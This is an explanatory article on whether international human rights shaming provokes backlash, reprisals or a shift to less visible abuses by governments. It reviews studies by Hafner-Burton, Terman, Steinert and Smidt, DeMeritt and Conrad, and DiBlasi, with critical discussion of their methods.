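# Backlash, defiance and worsened conduct after international shaming of governments

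## What international shaming is and what counts as backlash

Naming and shaming, or shaming, means publicly identifying a government as the violator of a norm and condemning it in order to change its conduct. Other governments, United Nations bodies, campaign groups such as Amnesty International, and the news media all do it. Human rights advocates rely on it heavily because they can rarely fine or vote out the governments they criticize. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1990s about whether shaming works, and many now suspect that it sometimes backfires. The usual word for this is backlash, which means a reaction to criticism that leaves conduct worse, or public support for the norm weaker, than it would have been without the criticism.

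Nigeria in the 1990s looks like a clear case of a government's conduct worsening after international shaming. General Sani Abacha seized power in November 1993 and ruled until his death in 1998, jailing critics and shooting protesters. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch published dozens of reports and press releases about him, and the UN General Assembly repeatedly asked him to free political prisoners. In 1995, despite American and European pressure, his government hanged the novelist Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight others who had campaigned for the Ogoni people of the Niger Delta. *Sticks and Stones*, Emilie Hafner-Burton's 2008 study of 145 countries, reports that terror worsened despite the publicity. Abacha did care about his image, and he put out a book and a video, both called *Not in Our Character*, that blamed Nigeria's bad reputation on tools of foreign propaganda.

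The order of events does not prove backlash, though. Abacha took and kept power by force, so he had reasons to escalate that had nothing to do with Amnesty. Some of the protests that his troops fired on gained momentum from the fall of President Suharto in Indonesia, which Nigerians had watched in crowded bars. Terror also rose again under his elected successor, Olusegun Obasanjo, who opened inquiries into past abuses and began to restructure the police. Obasanjo faced public criticism too, but the violence came mainly from ethnic and local fighting that he could not stop.

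### Who shames, and what counts as shaming

Governments criticise one another most systematically in the Universal Periodic Review, a UN procedure in which all member states assess each other's human rights records. *Backlash* (Terman 2016) uses it to examine how governments respond to different critics. International organisations usually condemn by resolution. *Shaming without naming* (Squatrito, Lundgren and Sommerer 2019) counts 3,066 public condemnations by 27 such organisations between 1980 and 2015, about a third of them over human rights. Many do not name the culprit, and in the UN General Assembly the share that do not rose from 12 percent in the 1980s to 62 percent in recent years. Condemnations that name no one fall outside the definition above, because no particular government has to answer them.

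The amount of international criticism a government receives is only loosely related to the severity of its abuses. Eleven countries received the worst possible score for political terror in 2000, but Hafner-Burton found just three of them (China, Russia and Sierra Leone) among the targets of Amnesty's ten most intense campaigns that year. The United Kingdom and the United States were also among the ten. This mismatch lets researchers compare similarly abusive governments that received different amounts of criticism.

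In a 2023 interview with UChicago News, Terman gave three reasons why states shame other governments: to enforce a norm, to win approval from an audience, and to stigmatise the target. Only the first reason requires the shaming state to hope that the target will improve.

Scholars disagree about how harsh criticism must be to count as shaming. Jack Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, reserves the term for emotionally charged denunciation that attacks the target's identity. His scale runs from factual reporting, constructive advice and numerical rankings, through pointed criticism of policy and the naming of legal violations, to shaming. He read ten recent Human Rights Watch reports and judged that six to eight of them shamed a government. All ten dealt with abuses that reflected widespread attitudes in the population, so ordinary citizens might have felt accused too.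 Counting every press release as shaming will mix mild criticism with humiliation, and may hide a reaction that only humiliation provokes.

### How criticism is supposed to change a government

One way shaming puts pressure on governments is by damaging their reputations. Leaders want other governments to regard them as respectable, and a bad reputation can also cost money. Using trade data for 1990–2008, *Human Rights NGO Shaming and the Exports of Abusive States* (2016) finds that abuse hurt a country's exports more when campaign groups drew more attention to it. Exports to countries with similarly bad records did not suffer.

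Shaming can also work through the target government's own citizens. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* describes campaign groups pressing a government "from below", by helping domestic activists, and "from above", by recruiting other states and international bodies. Foreign attention can give local opponents information, allies and some protection. But Hafner-Burton points out that a ruler who sees publicity strengthening the opposition has a reason to crush it before it grows.

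The best-known account of how these pressures add up is the "spiral model", which Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink published in 1999. Risse and Ropp, in *Introduction and overview*, restated it in 2013 as five phases:

1. Repression. The government abuses its opponents, and so little information gets out that nobody can make it answer.
2. Denial. Campaigners gather enough evidence to accuse it, and the government responds with outrage and rejects their right to judge.
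3. Tactical concessions. To get the critics off its back, it releases a few prisoners, tolerates some demonstrations or signs a treaty.
4. Prescriptive status. It ratifies treaties, changes domestic law, sets up human rights institutions, and its officials routinely refer to the norms.
5. Rule-consistent behaviour. Conduct comes to match the rules, as local reformers with foreign support defeat their domestic opponents.

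Iran's response to protests in 2022 is an example of the second phase. Mahsa Amini died after a beating in the custody of the morality police, and by that December security forces had killed an estimated 481 protesters. Ida Braad Albek recounts in *The End of Shame?* (2025) that the authorities attributed Amini's death to a heart attack and described the protesters as violent troublemakers paid by Iran's enemies. Risse and Ropp see some value even in denials like these, because a government that argues with its critics is at least engaging with them.

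The theory depends mostly on the third phase, in which the government makes concessions it does not mean and expects to give up little. But once it has signed a convention against torture, it can no longer easily say that torture is nobody else's business. It has to claim that it does not torture, and its citizens can compare the evidence with what the treaty requires. Domestic groups use the new room to organise, which makes it harder for the government to go back. Sometimes the commitment binds a successor instead. Ferdinand Marcos adopted some human rights norms in the Philippines for tactical reasons, and the state took them up as its own under Corazon Aquino, who replaced him.

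Risse and Ropp call this phase precarious, since a government facing newly mobilised opponents may choose unrelenting repression over further concessions. The model therefore allows for conduct to get worse. Terman objects that it explains such failures by too little pressure or by outside forces such as material interests, and never by the shaming itself. Risse and Ropp concede other faults. They had said too little about how governments get from commitment to compliance, assumed that every state could control its own territory and agents, and neglected powerful violators such as the United States and China. Their early success cases (Chile, South Africa, the Philippines, Poland and Czechoslovakia) also came around the end of the Cold War, when, as Albek notes, international conditions were unusually favourable.

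### What can happen after criticism

A target has more choices than to obey or ignore its critics.

- It may comply. South Africa is the example that advocates like to cite: protections for human rights improved there after years of international condemnation of apartheid.
- It may carry on as before. In 2000 Amnesty issued more than two dozen news releases condemning Israel, and the UN Commission on Human Rights passed resolutions to the same effect. Hafner-Burton lists Israel among the countries where such publicity had no apparent result.
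- It may answer with defiance, meaning an open refusal to comply, whether or not the conduct itself gets worse. After the European Union decided in 2015 to label goods from the occupied Palestinian territories, Israel's ambassador in Washington announced that all the embassy's holiday gifts would come from the West Bank and the Golan Heights.
- It may escalate the abuse. During Zimbabwe's 2008 election, with President Robert Mugabe already under heavy foreign criticism, his supporters beat and tortured the opposition leader Morgan Tsvangirai and persecuted Tsvangirai's followers until he withdrew.
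- It may turn to reprisal, the punishment of people who supply information to outside critics. Chinese police detained the activist Cao Shunli in September 2013 as she set out for Geneva, weeks before the UN reviewed China's record. She died the following March after months in custody.
- It may resort to tactical substitution, reducing the violation that draws criticism while increasing another that is less visible or less criticised. Hafner-Burton sees something close to this in Augusto Pinochet's Chile, which made some improvements under pressure while continuing or worsening other abuses.
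- It may leave the institution where the criticism takes place, as Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019.

Terman uses "defiance" in a stronger sense than the one above, to mean an increase in the offending behaviour. It seems better to distinguish what a government says from what it does, because a furious speech at the UN is easy to make and may even hide that the government is quietly backing down.

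None of these outcomes is backlash by definition, because backlash means that conduct is worse than it would have been without the criticism. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government killed 100 people in the year before a campaign and 120 in the year after. If it would have killed 150 without the campaign, the campaign saved 30 lives. If killings instead fell from 100 to 90 but would have fallen to 60 without the campaign, the result is backlash despite the apparent progress. Hafner-Burton credits this point to the political scientist James Fearon and accepts that it could explain her own results, since criticised governments may use more terror afterwards but less than they would have used without criticism. Her example is the Israeli military's restraint in responding to the Palestinian Intifada, so she places Israel under "no apparent effect" on one page and treats it as a possible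 success on another.

For this reason, people close to a case can disagree about it. Amina Lawal was a Nigerian woman sentenced to death by stoning for adultery. One petition for her, reproduced in BAOBAB for Women's Human Rights' *Nigeria* (2003), gathered more than 2.6 million signatures and claimed that a similar campaign had saved another woman, Safiya. In May 2003 BAOBAB for Women's Human Rights (2003), the Nigerian feminist group that had organised Lawal's defence, asked foreigners to stop the protest letters because it thought they might be damaging her case. According to Terman, activists reported that some officials had become more determined to carry out the sentence after letters arrived with Western postage. An appeal court freed Lawal that September, but the verdict does not show whether the letters helped her, endangered her or made no difference.

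### How researchers try to tell

Comparing many countries helps, but it requires numerical scores for repression. For one widely used measure, the CIRI index, coders read the US State Department's annual country reports and give each government a mark from 0 (no violations) to 2 (substantial violations) for each of four physical integrity violations: killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment. Hafner-Burton uses the total, which runs from 0 to 8. For political rights, such as fair elections, she uses ratings by the American organisation Freedom House. Such scores are coarse. A government already at the top of the scale cannot score any worse, whatever it does, and closer scrutiny may raise a score by bringing hidden abuses into the reports, even when the government's conduct has not changed.

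Criticism needs a number too. Amnesty issued eight press releases and eleven background reports on Iran in 2000, so Iran's count for that year is nineteen. In simplified form, the researcher then estimates an equation like this for every country and year:

*repression this year = a + b × repression last year + c × criticism last year + other traits of the country + error*

The other traits include income, population, democracy and war. If *c* is positive, more repression tends to follow criticism among countries that are alike on these measures. This doesn't prove that criticism causes repression, because critics may single out governments that were already getting worse (the selection effect).

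One way around the problem is to use an instrumental variable, which changes how much criticism a government receives but affects its conduct in no other way. The researcher uses it to predict criticism, then checks whether repression changes with the predicted part alone. For her analysis of terror, Hafner-Burton used the size of a country's armed forces and the share of General Assembly votes it fails to cast. These instruments predicted criticism only weakly. The standard test statistic was 6.78, below the most lenient of the usual thresholds, 7.25, and she advises particular caution with the terror results. It is also hard to believe that the size of a country's armed forces has no direct effect on repression.

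Survey experiments avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning who receives the criticism. Albek gave 2,194 people in the Philippines an account of police violently breaking up a peaceful protest on government orders. One group read nothing more. Another also read a condemnation by Amnesty International, and three others read the condemnation followed by one of three government replies. Because the groups were assigned at random, any difference in their answers beyond random variation must come from the texts. The method measures opinion a few minutes after people read about an invented event, so it cannot show what a government would do.

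### Four views

Researchers using these imperfect tools have come to different conclusions. Some hold that criticism worsens conduct because it threatens rulers or insults the people they rule. Others think that it displaces abuse, as governments reduce the abuses outsiders are watching and commit more of other kinds. A third group holds that criticism restrains governments, at least when, as OpenGlobalRights reports, other states and international organisations join campaigners in making it. Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* that the effect depends on the critic, since rivals are quick to condemn and tend to provoke resistance, while friends and allies have the most influence but are reluctant to use it.

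## The case that criticism makes repression worse

Even fair, respectful criticism can make repression worse by encouraging the people it is meant to help. When more of them join protests or stand for office, a ruler who depends on fear to stay in power may come to see arrests that might have waited a year as urgent.

Hafner-Burton expects the danger to be greatest during elections, independence movements and territorial disputes, when an opposition has something definite to win. Before Ethiopia's 2005 parliamentary elections, the authorities tortured, imprisoned and harassed critics and opposition members. She adds that militias and gangs may stage atrocities to get the world's attention, and that the state then responds with more repression. She suggests that this may help explain why the Movement for the Emancipation of the Niger Delta blew up oil pipelines and took hostages in Nigeria.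 If armed groups act for this reason, terror would rise even if the government did not care what Amnesty wrote.

Examples can't settle the matter, since plenty of governments crack down before elections without any foreign encouragement.

### Terror and political rights in 145 countries

Hafner-Burton's data run from 1975 to 2000, although her scores for political terror begin in 1981. For each year, she counted Amnesty's documents on each country and human rights articles in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and recorded whether the UN Commission on Human Rights passed a resolution condemning the country. A fourth measure, from 0 to 3, is how many of these three kinds of critic (campaigners, news media and the UN) criticised the country that year. She then looked at the following year's political terror, on a scale from 0 to 8, and abuses of political rights, on a scale from 0 to 6, with higher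 scores being worse on both.

Of the four measures, only Amnesty's criticism had a statistically significant relationship with terror. The coefficient is 0.015, which means little until one knows the units. Her measure is the logarithm of the number of Amnesty documents, adjusted so that its average is zero, and it runs from −2.303 for the least criticised countries to 4.345 for the most criticised. Going from one end to the other therefore changes the predicted terror score by

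*(4.345 + 2.303) × 0.015 = 6.648 × 0.015 ≈ 0.10*

or a tenth of a point in the first year. If ten countries all went from the least criticism to the most, one would expect a single one of them to score a single point worse. Civil war, in the same equation, goes with a rise of 0.29.

The effect could build up, because terror in one year tends to carry over into the next. The coefficients on terror in the three preceding years are 0.414, 0.170 and 0.188, which add up to 0.772. A country that stayed at the top of Amnesty's range for many years would end up about 0.44 points higher on terror (0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.772)) than a country that stayed at the bottom. That is no longer trivial, but it assumes that the campaign stays at record intensity for all those years.

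The results are stronger for particular kinds of terror. Each additional kind of critic was associated with a rise of 0.047 in torture on its 0-to-2 scale (p = 0.006, meaning chance alone would produce so large a figure about six times in a thousand) and of 0.029 in disappearances (p = 0.017). A country that all three critics condemned would score about 0.14 points higher on torture than one that all three ignored. The figures for killing and political imprisonment were also positive, but they could more easily be due to chance. The torture and disappearance figures are probably the article's best evidence that criticism makes things worse. But these are also the abuses that governments try hardest to hide, so their scores are the most likely to rise merely because of closer scrutiny.

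Political rights, by contrast, may have improved. The change in the year after criticism was too small to distinguish from zero, but three years after criticism, abuses of political rights had fallen by 0.070 points (p = 0.045). Hafner-Burton offers two reasons why a government might improve political rights while its use of terror continued or grew. It is easier to pass an election law than to control every policeman and prison guard. Or the government may hold the election to please its critics and use terror to make sure it wins. In Nigeria, Abacha held local elections while his forces terrorised citizens to keep them away from the polls. It would be a mistake to count an election like that as progress.

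Her findings on treaties fit poorly with the spiral model, which holds that a government becomes easier to embarrass once it has signed up to a norm. Countries that had ratified the UN Convention against Torture killed more of their citizens after criticism than countries that had not (0.076, p = 0.004). Democracies responded no better than other governments.

### Did the criticism cause the terror?

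Hafner-Burton's answer to this question depends on her instrumental-variable results, which are inconclusive for terror. The estimate is 0.166 points for each additional kind of critic, about three times the ordinary estimate of 0.055, but it is not statistically significant. The reported test statistic of 0.60 implies a confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to +0.7, so criticism might have made terror a good deal worse or reduced it.

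She calls the result largely consistent with her other estimates, and it does have the same sign. But this agreement adds little support, because the instruments predict criticism poorly (the first-stage F statistic is the 6.78 mentioned earlier). As she points out in a footnote, weak instruments bias the estimate towards that of the ordinary regression they are supposed to correct.

Her instruments are stronger for political rights, where the first-stage statistic is 21.5. Each additional kind of critic is associated with a 0.123-point fall in abuses, which is on the edge of statistical significance. So although the article is known for its discouraging findings, its better-supported causal estimate shows an improvement. But two of the instruments are American military aid and development aid, and it is hard to believe that aid affects a country's elections only by changing how much criticism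 the country attracts.

The pattern also varies by region. In a smaller sample of forty countries, more terror followed criticism in the Americas, Asia and the Middle East. When Hafner-Burton compared each country only with itself at other times, the result for the Americas became larger, but the results for Asia and the Middle East were no longer significant.

None of these regressions directly tests the explanation about threatened rulers. A direct test would compare criticism that arrives before an election or during an insurgency with criticism that arrives at a quieter time. Hafner-Burton checked whether the effect depended on treaties and on democracy, but for elections and insurgencies she relied on cases such as Nigeria and Zimbabwe. Her data show that terror rarely fell after criticism and sometimes rose a little. This is evidence against the view that publicity stops torture by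 itself, but it falls well short of showing that publicity causes torture.

### Letters that name the complainant

Criticism can also do harm in a simpler way, by revealing to a government whom to punish. Steinert and Smidt (2025), in *The Backlash Against Civil Society Participation in International Organizations*, examine this possibility using letters from the UN's Special Procedures, independent experts who work for the Human Rights Council. Most of the experts cover a theme, such as torture or women's rights. Anyone can send them a complaint without first going to court at home. If the experts take it up, they write to the government to set out the allegation and ask for an explanation. The UN later publishes the letter.

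By default the letter names the alleged victims. In 2017 the experts wrote to Turkey about the detention of two human rights defenders, and the letter named both of them, Veli Acu and Günal Kurşun, and their organisation, the Human Rights Agenda Association.

A government may deter further complaints by jailing a complainant, whereas giving way may encourage them. Retaliation also has few consequences for the government, because the experts' recommendations are not binding and the UN has little capacity to find out what happened to a complainant afterwards. Steinert and Smidt add that the letters give governments useful intelligence. Indiscriminate repression reduces a government's legitimacy and can provoke a backlash at home, but a published letter allows it to target particular people who have just shown they are determined enough to appeal to the UN.

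The point about deterrence seems stronger than the one about intelligence, at least for well-known groups. Algeria banned the Algerian League for the Defence of Human Rights, one of the country's oldest civil society organisations, for submitting "false information" to the UN experts. The government already knew about the League without a letter from Geneva. Publishing a name could matter much more for an unknown villager or a prisoner's cousin.

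To see whether this happens generally, Steinert and Smidt first compared countries between 2011 and 2022, using two measures of harm. The first is how severely each government represses civil society organisations, as rated by country specialists for the V-Dem project. The second, which they coded themselves, is whether the UN Secretary-General's annual report on reprisals accuses the government of punishing people for cooperating with the UN.

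Repression produces complaints, and complaints produce letters, which makes it hard to tell whether letters worsen repression. The researchers therefore use two instruments for the number of letters, the number of newly appointed experts in a year and the total number of experts. Letters rise with the total number of experts but fall when many are new, because new experts write fewer while they learn the job. Neither number should depend on how a government such as Kenya's treats its campaigners. The instruments also predict the number of letters well, with a first-stage F statistic of 28.3, compared with Hafner-Burton's 6.78 for terror.

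By these estimates, one additional letter raises repression of civil society by 6.5 percent of a standard deviation and the reprisals measure by 24.3 percent of one. A standard deviation is the typical distance of a country's score from the average. Steinert and Smidt found effects in the same direction in four simpler models without the instruments, and in both democracies and autocracies.

These are very large effects for one letter. United Nations experts sent 665 of them in 2024, to 124 states and 145 other recipients, an average of at most about five per recipient state. Steinert and Smidt note that the 6.5 percent is about six times the change their model associates with the outbreak of an armed conflict. They present this as a sign of how much the letters matter, but it could equally mean that the estimate is too high.

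The figure for reprisals has a similar problem. If the Secretary-General's report names one country in six, about the recent rate, the standard deviation of this yes-or-no measure is about 0.37, and 24.3 percent of that is 9 percentage points per letter. Ten additional letters would then raise an average country's chance of appearing in the report from one in six to more than 100 percent. The estimate may be reasonable for a small change in the number of letters, but it cannot hold for a large one.

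### Could a worldwide trend produce the result?

In any given year, the number of new experts and the total number are the same for every country. The instruments therefore only compare years, and twelve years of data give only twelve values of each, however many countries are included. Suppose the UN added experts during the 2010s while many governments were becoming harsher towards civil society for unrelated reasons, perhaps because they were copying each other's laws on foreign funding. Letters and repression would rise together, and the method would wrongly attribute the increase in repression to the letters.

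Researchers usually account for worldwide trends by adding a separate adjustment for each year, but that is impossible here because the adjustments would absorb all the variation in the instruments.

Steinert and Smidt defend the instruments mainly by arguing that the UN creates posts according to its own priorities and fills them for fixed terms, so conditions in any one country should not affect either number. They also adjust for each country's permanent characteristics and for its income, education, armed conflicts, media freedom and courts in the preceding year. They adjust for visits by UN experts too, because country visits are the experts' other main activity.

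This deals with the worry that something about Kenya drives the number of experts. It deals less well with the worry that something about the 2010s drives both the number of experts and repression, because permanent characteristics cannot capture a trend and the controls listed for the instrumental model do not include one. Steinert and Smidt say that the total number of experts depends partly on the global human rights situation, which is the kind of connection that would create this problem. Turnover looks safer than the total because fixed terms should make new appointments come in waves, which are harder to confuse with a steady trend.

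Some of their other checks test whether the letters merely follow a crackdown already in progress. They dropped the experts' urgent appeals, which try to prevent an imminent violation, and kept only letters about violations that had already happened. Separately, they dropped every letter signed by the UN's expert on human rights defenders, whose job is to write about attacks on defenders. The results held both times. They also found that governments that had been more repressive did not receive more letters, and if anything received slightly fewer. These checks make it more believable that letters do some harm, but they don't make the size of the estimate more believable, because that comes from the instruments.

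### What organisations and newspapers reported

Figures for whole countries cannot show that governments punish the same groups that complained. Steinert and Smidt therefore chose fifteen countries at random from those that had received more than forty letters, including Algeria, Brazil, India, Spain and Uganda, and looked for every organisation the letters mentioned. They found 485, of which 66 (13.6 percent) answered a survey.

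Many of the 66 said their relations with the government had worsened since the complaint, and very few reported an improvement. Several thought the government had become somewhat more repressive towards society, and none thought it had become less so.

Seven out of eight organisations are missing from the survey, so the result could be biased in either direction. Some of the groups no longer existed, and if the government had closed them, the survey leaves out the worst cases. But groups with a grievance may be keener than others to talk about their government. Steinert and Smidt tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague about the purpose of the research, and they found no systematic differences between the websites of the groups that answered and those that didn't. That is somewhat reassuring, though you can't usually tell from a group's website how angry its members are.

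The survey also asked each organisation to rate its relations with the government in every year since the complaints procedure began, so the researchers could compare each group's ratings before and after a letter first mentioned it. Ratings were lower afterwards in every model. But the difference was not statistically significant in the simplest model, or in the one that adjusted for both permanent differences between the groups and the previous year's rating. It was significant in Steinert and Smidt's preferred model, which estimated a fall of 95 percent of a standard deviation. This model uses the same instruments as the comparison of countries, so a general worsening of relations during those years could bias its estimate in the same way.

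Another problem is that few people can reliably remember how they got on with a ministry nine years ago. As a check, Steinert and Smidt looked only at ratings for 2022, the most recent year. Groups that a letter had first mentioned long before gave better ratings than groups mentioned recently. This fits with harm that fades over time, and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of earlier years.

For India, Steinert and Smidt relied on journalists' reports instead of the organisations' own. They searched a newspaper archive, year by year, for all 70 Indian organisations that the letters mentioned between 2010 and 2022. For example, they recorded a case of repression against the Narmada Bachao Andolan because a newspaper reported in August 2017 that police had forcibly taken Medha Patkar and five of its other activists into custody. After a letter mentioned an organisation, the risk that a newspaper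 would report repression against it rose by 0.47 standard deviations in the most demanding model.

Newspapers may simply pay more attention to a group once the UN has written about it. India's government was also cracking down on civil society throughout the period, so groups might have had more trouble in later years even without a letter. Steinert and Smidt reply that a national crackdown cannot explain why particular groups got into trouble after the letters that mentioned them. This would fully answer the objection if they compared, within the same year, groups that a letter had mentioned with groups that no letter had yet mentioned. Their stated controls account for the national trend less directly, through a rating of how much journalists in India are harassed.

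The best reply comes from monthly data. For 27 organisations, the letter and the repression fell in the same year, so yearly data could not show which came first. Steinert and Smidt went back to the newspapers and recorded events by month. Reports of repression were more common in the months after the letter than in the months before. A slow national trend would not easily produce that increase, but extra press attention could.

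### Recorded reprisals in 2025 and 2026

Nassera Dutour is the president of SOS Disparus, the largest association in Algeria for families of people forcibly disappeared by the state or armed groups. MENA Rights Group's *Intimidation and reprisals for cooperation with the UN* describes what happened after she went to Geneva in June 2025, spoke at an event during a Human Rights Council session, and met diplomats and UN experts. When she flew to Algiers on 30 July, border police questioned her for three hours about her community work and deported her to France, although she had a valid Algerian passport. In September she spoke in the Council's annual debate on reprisals. On 16 March 2026 the authorities closed and sealed her association's headquarters. Two days later police ordered five relatives of missing people to break up their weekly gathering.

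The order of events suggests reprisal, but the authorities never said so. They gave no legal reason for turning her away and referred only to her membership of an NGO. They were also pursuing critics for what they said inside Algeria. In February and March 2026, courts there sentenced the journalist Mustapha Bendjama to prison over his articles and social media posts. SOS Disparus might have lost its office even if its president had stayed away from Geneva.

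Sometimes the connection is harder to dispute. Egyptian authorities arrested the lawyer Ebrahim Metwally in September 2017 as he travelled to meet the UN's working group on disappearances. A Cairo court cleared him in 2019, but according to MENA Rights Group he was still in detention in spring 2026, with hearings due in three cases.

The Secretary-General's 2026 report cites reprisals in 32 states. Eight of them, including China, Egypt, France and India, sat on the Human Rights Council at the time, according to the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a campaign group that supports activists who work with the UN (*Human Rights Council reprisals debate highlights growing trend of transnational repression*, 2026). The Secretary-General's report left out verified claims about four more countries because publication might have endangered the victims. In 15 of the 32 states, governments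 or others had targeted people abroad, affecting at least 43 individuals and four organisations. The UK government (2025) told the Council that two activists from Hong Kong, Anna Kwok and Carmen Lau, faced arrest warrants and bounties after they took part in the UN's review of China.

The number of states cited is not good evidence of a trend in reprisals. The 2025 report also cited 32, as ISHR noted at the time, but a state counts once whether it harasses one person or fifty. Many victims never come forward because they fear further harm, according to Global Issues' *UN report warns of reprisals against those who collaborate in defence of human rights* (2026). And if threats deter everyone from contacting the UN, there may be no reprisal to record.

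A more serious weakness is that lists of cases omit people who cooperated with the UN and came to no harm. The Secretary-General's previous report, United Nations (2025), does include two sets of figures from which a proportion can be calculated. Of 152 cases that had reached the World Bank's Inspection Panel, which hears complaints from people affected by the bank's projects, 62 included allegations of reprisals. The report also cites a survey sent to 55 women who had briefed the Security Council in 2024. Of the 25 who answered, seven reported concerns about reprisals connected with their briefings. The share of all 55 with such concerns could therefore be anywhere from an eighth, which would still be high for a single appearance at the UN, to two thirds.

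The records also support Steinert and Smidt's claim that governments suffer little for retaliating. Sinclair (2026), in *Ending intimidation and reprisals against those who cooperate with the UN*, recalls that Germany was the only state to raise a specific case when the Human Rights Council first debated the annual report, in 2018. Half the states accused in the report spoke to deny the accusations.

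Reprisals can happen while a government's conduct improves in other ways, and Steinert and Smidt don't dispute findings that complaints to the UN can reduce abuse across a country. A campaign might get prisoners released but lead the government to jail the person who reported their cases. Whether that counts as backlash overall depends on how many people gain and how badly the others suffer, and neither the letters nor the annual reports include that calculation.

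Steinert and Smidt want the UN to withhold victims' names as standard practice and to accept complaints submitted anonymously. They admit that the UN cannot ask a government to release a prisoner without naming that prisoner. Sinclair wants more publicity in some cases, arguing that public statements can deter reprisals and protect victims. Some victims seem to agree. In every case in MENA Rights Group's submission, the victim or a relative consented to the Secretary-General raising it in public.

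## The case that governments switch to less visible abuses

A government can avoid criticism by punishing the people who talk to the UN, or by abusing people in ways that outsiders are less likely to notice or condemn. A ruler usually has several methods of silencing an opponent. If criticism makes one method more damaging to the ruler, who still wants the opponent silenced, the ruler is likely to use the others more.

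Suppose, with invented figures, that a ruler wants to silence 100 opponents. Killing one brings 2 units of trouble, such as lost aid or angry crowds. Making one disappear brings 3, because it takes secret prisons and guards who keep quiet. The ruler kills all 100, for a total of 200 units. Then the UN condemns the killings, and the trouble from each one rises to 5 units. Disappearance is now less trouble than killing, but 100 disappearances would bring 300 units, so the ruler may decide to silence only 70 opponents. Killings would then fall from 100 to none, disappearances would rise from none to 70, and 30 people would be safe.

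On this reasoning alone, criticism should not increase the total number of people a ruler silences, because it doesn't make any method easier to use. The total could still rise if a quiet method frightens fewer bystanders, so that the ruler has to use it on more people. Jacqueline DeMeritt and Courtenay Conrad, two American political scientists, give another possible reason in *Repression Substitution* (2019). They argue that criticism weakens a government and encourages new challengers just as the ruler's usual way of dealing with opponents becomes harder.

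### UN criticism of specific abuses

Hafner-Burton had already contrasted terror with political rights, but she measured how much criticism a government received, not which abuse it concerned. DeMeritt and Conrad recorded which physical integrity violations the UN Commission on Human Rights, and later the Human Rights Council, condemned in each country and year. They then used CIRI scores to see which violations fell and which rose. Criticism of one violation was associated with a fall in that violation and a rise in others. Governments that cut back one abuse sometimes took up as many as three more.

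The UN rarely criticises one abuse at a time, which makes the pattern harder to interpret. Of the country-years in which it condemned any physical integrity violation, only 17 percent involved only one type. If a resolution condemns killing, torture and disappearance together, political imprisonment is the only one of the four violations the government can still switch to.

The pattern could also appear without any effect of criticism. The UN is most likely to condemn killing when killing is unusually bad. A country with the worst possible score for killing can only stay there or improve, while a country with the best possible score for disappearances can only stay there or get worse. So the condemned abuse would tend to fall and the others to rise anyway. DeMeritt and Conrad report that their results hold when they control for the level of each violation, which should remove much of this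 problem.

DeMeritt and Conrad also argue that selection should make their result harder to find, because the UN tends to criticise governments with bad records, and those are the least likely to change. This is a fair point about the fall in the condemned abuse, but it is less reassuring about the rise in other abuses, since a government that was already getting harsher would show that rise anyway. They hesitate to call the relationship causal.

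### Torture without marks, and disappearances

Torturers can cause great pain without leaving scars for a visiting doctor to photograph. The political scientist Darius Rejali calls this stealth torture. Under Brazil's military regime, torturers were instructed to press hard without leaving marks. *The Leader's Toolkit* (DiBlasi 2020) cites Hafner-Burton and James Ron's observation that governments under pressure from human rights groups replace brutal torture with more sophisticated techniques. This switching is very hard to count because a government that does it well leaves nothing to record.

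Disappearances leave more of a trace, since families report them. *The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the strategic shift* (2015), by Caroline Payne and Rodwan Abouharb, finds that governments that had joined the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights were more likely than non-members to switch from killing opponents openly to making them disappear. In The Conversation's *Forced disappearances are on the rise*, Abouharb attributes this to the closer scrutiny that membership brings, which makes an obvious killing a liability. Without a body, the government can deny involvement and take credit for the fall in killings.

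Joining a treaty differs from being criticised, though, and governments choose whether to join. Abouharb also notes that the number of countries with 50 or more disappearances rose from 12 in 2012 to 19 in 2015. That count leaves out killings in the same countries, so it doesn't show whether disappearances replaced them.

### Violence before election day

Political parties and governments can also change when they use violence. Most election observers are present on election day, so anyone who wants to scare voters can do it a month earlier. *All Quiet on Election Day?* (Daxecker 2012) used African elections between 1990 and 2009 to test, among other hypotheses, whether credible international observers make violence more likely before the vote. This is a better test than looking at election day alone, because a quiet election day might mean that observers had prevented violence rather than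 shifted it earlier.

The published version, *All quiet on election day?* (2014), concludes that observers shift some intimidation to the pre-election period. The United States Institute of Peace's *Violence Prevention through Election Observation* (2020) accepts that this may happen in some elections but still counts observers among the main international tools against electoral violence. Observers could reduce that risk by arriving earlier, but it is much harder to get monitors into every secret prison before abuses occur.

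### Militias that the government can disown

A government may use the same method but have someone else carry it out. In 1999, police in Iran let members of a militia called Ansar-e Hezbollah into a student dormitory. Four students died and 300 were wounded. The interior minister said his ministry had not approved the attack, and even Ayatollah Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, criticised it.

DiBlasi examined 143 countries between 1986 and 2000 and found that governments were more likely to create informal militias in the year after criticism. These militias work for a government without any official link to it. The chance that a country would create one rose from 1.13 percent without criticism from the UN Commission on Human Rights to 2.95 percent after a public resolution. For Amnesty, it rose from 0.55 percent without criticism to 1.58 percent after a press release. These increases are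 proportionally large, but if the Commission condemned 100 otherwise average countries, one would expect only about two more of them to create an informal militia.

DiBlasi's main example, Nigeria, is weaker than it looks. Amnesty criticised the country 17 times in 1998 and the Commission passed a resolution against it. In 1999 a vigilante group called the Bakassi Boys appeared, which received money and equipment from officials and killed hundreds of people. Amnesty's criticisms fell to four that year, and DiBlasi infers that the militia protected the government's reputation. But the dictator Abacha had died in 1998 and an elected government took over in 1999, which is a much simpler explanation for the drop. DiBlasi's examples of official denials also come from the governor of Abia state and a state police commissioner, whereas the earlier criticism was of a national dictatorship.

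DiBlasi also reports that repression afterwards stayed the same or got worse in 333 of 372 cases (about 89 percent) where governments created informal militias after criticism from Amnesty, compared with 78 percent where they created none. But her data contain only 151 new informal militias, so most of the 372 cases can't involve a separate new militia. They may include years in which a militia already existed.

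Even a solid link between criticism and militias would show substitution only if the army and police also committed fewer abuses. Koren and Mukherjee (2021), in *Civil Dissent and Repression*, argue that regular forces and militias complement each other, so a government with both can repress more than it could with either alone. *The Blame Game*, a dissertation on civil wars, points out that governments with militias sometimes use regular troops for abuses anyway. It adds that militias also appear where no institution could hold the government to account, so deniability would seem less useful there.

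### Visible reforms under UN review

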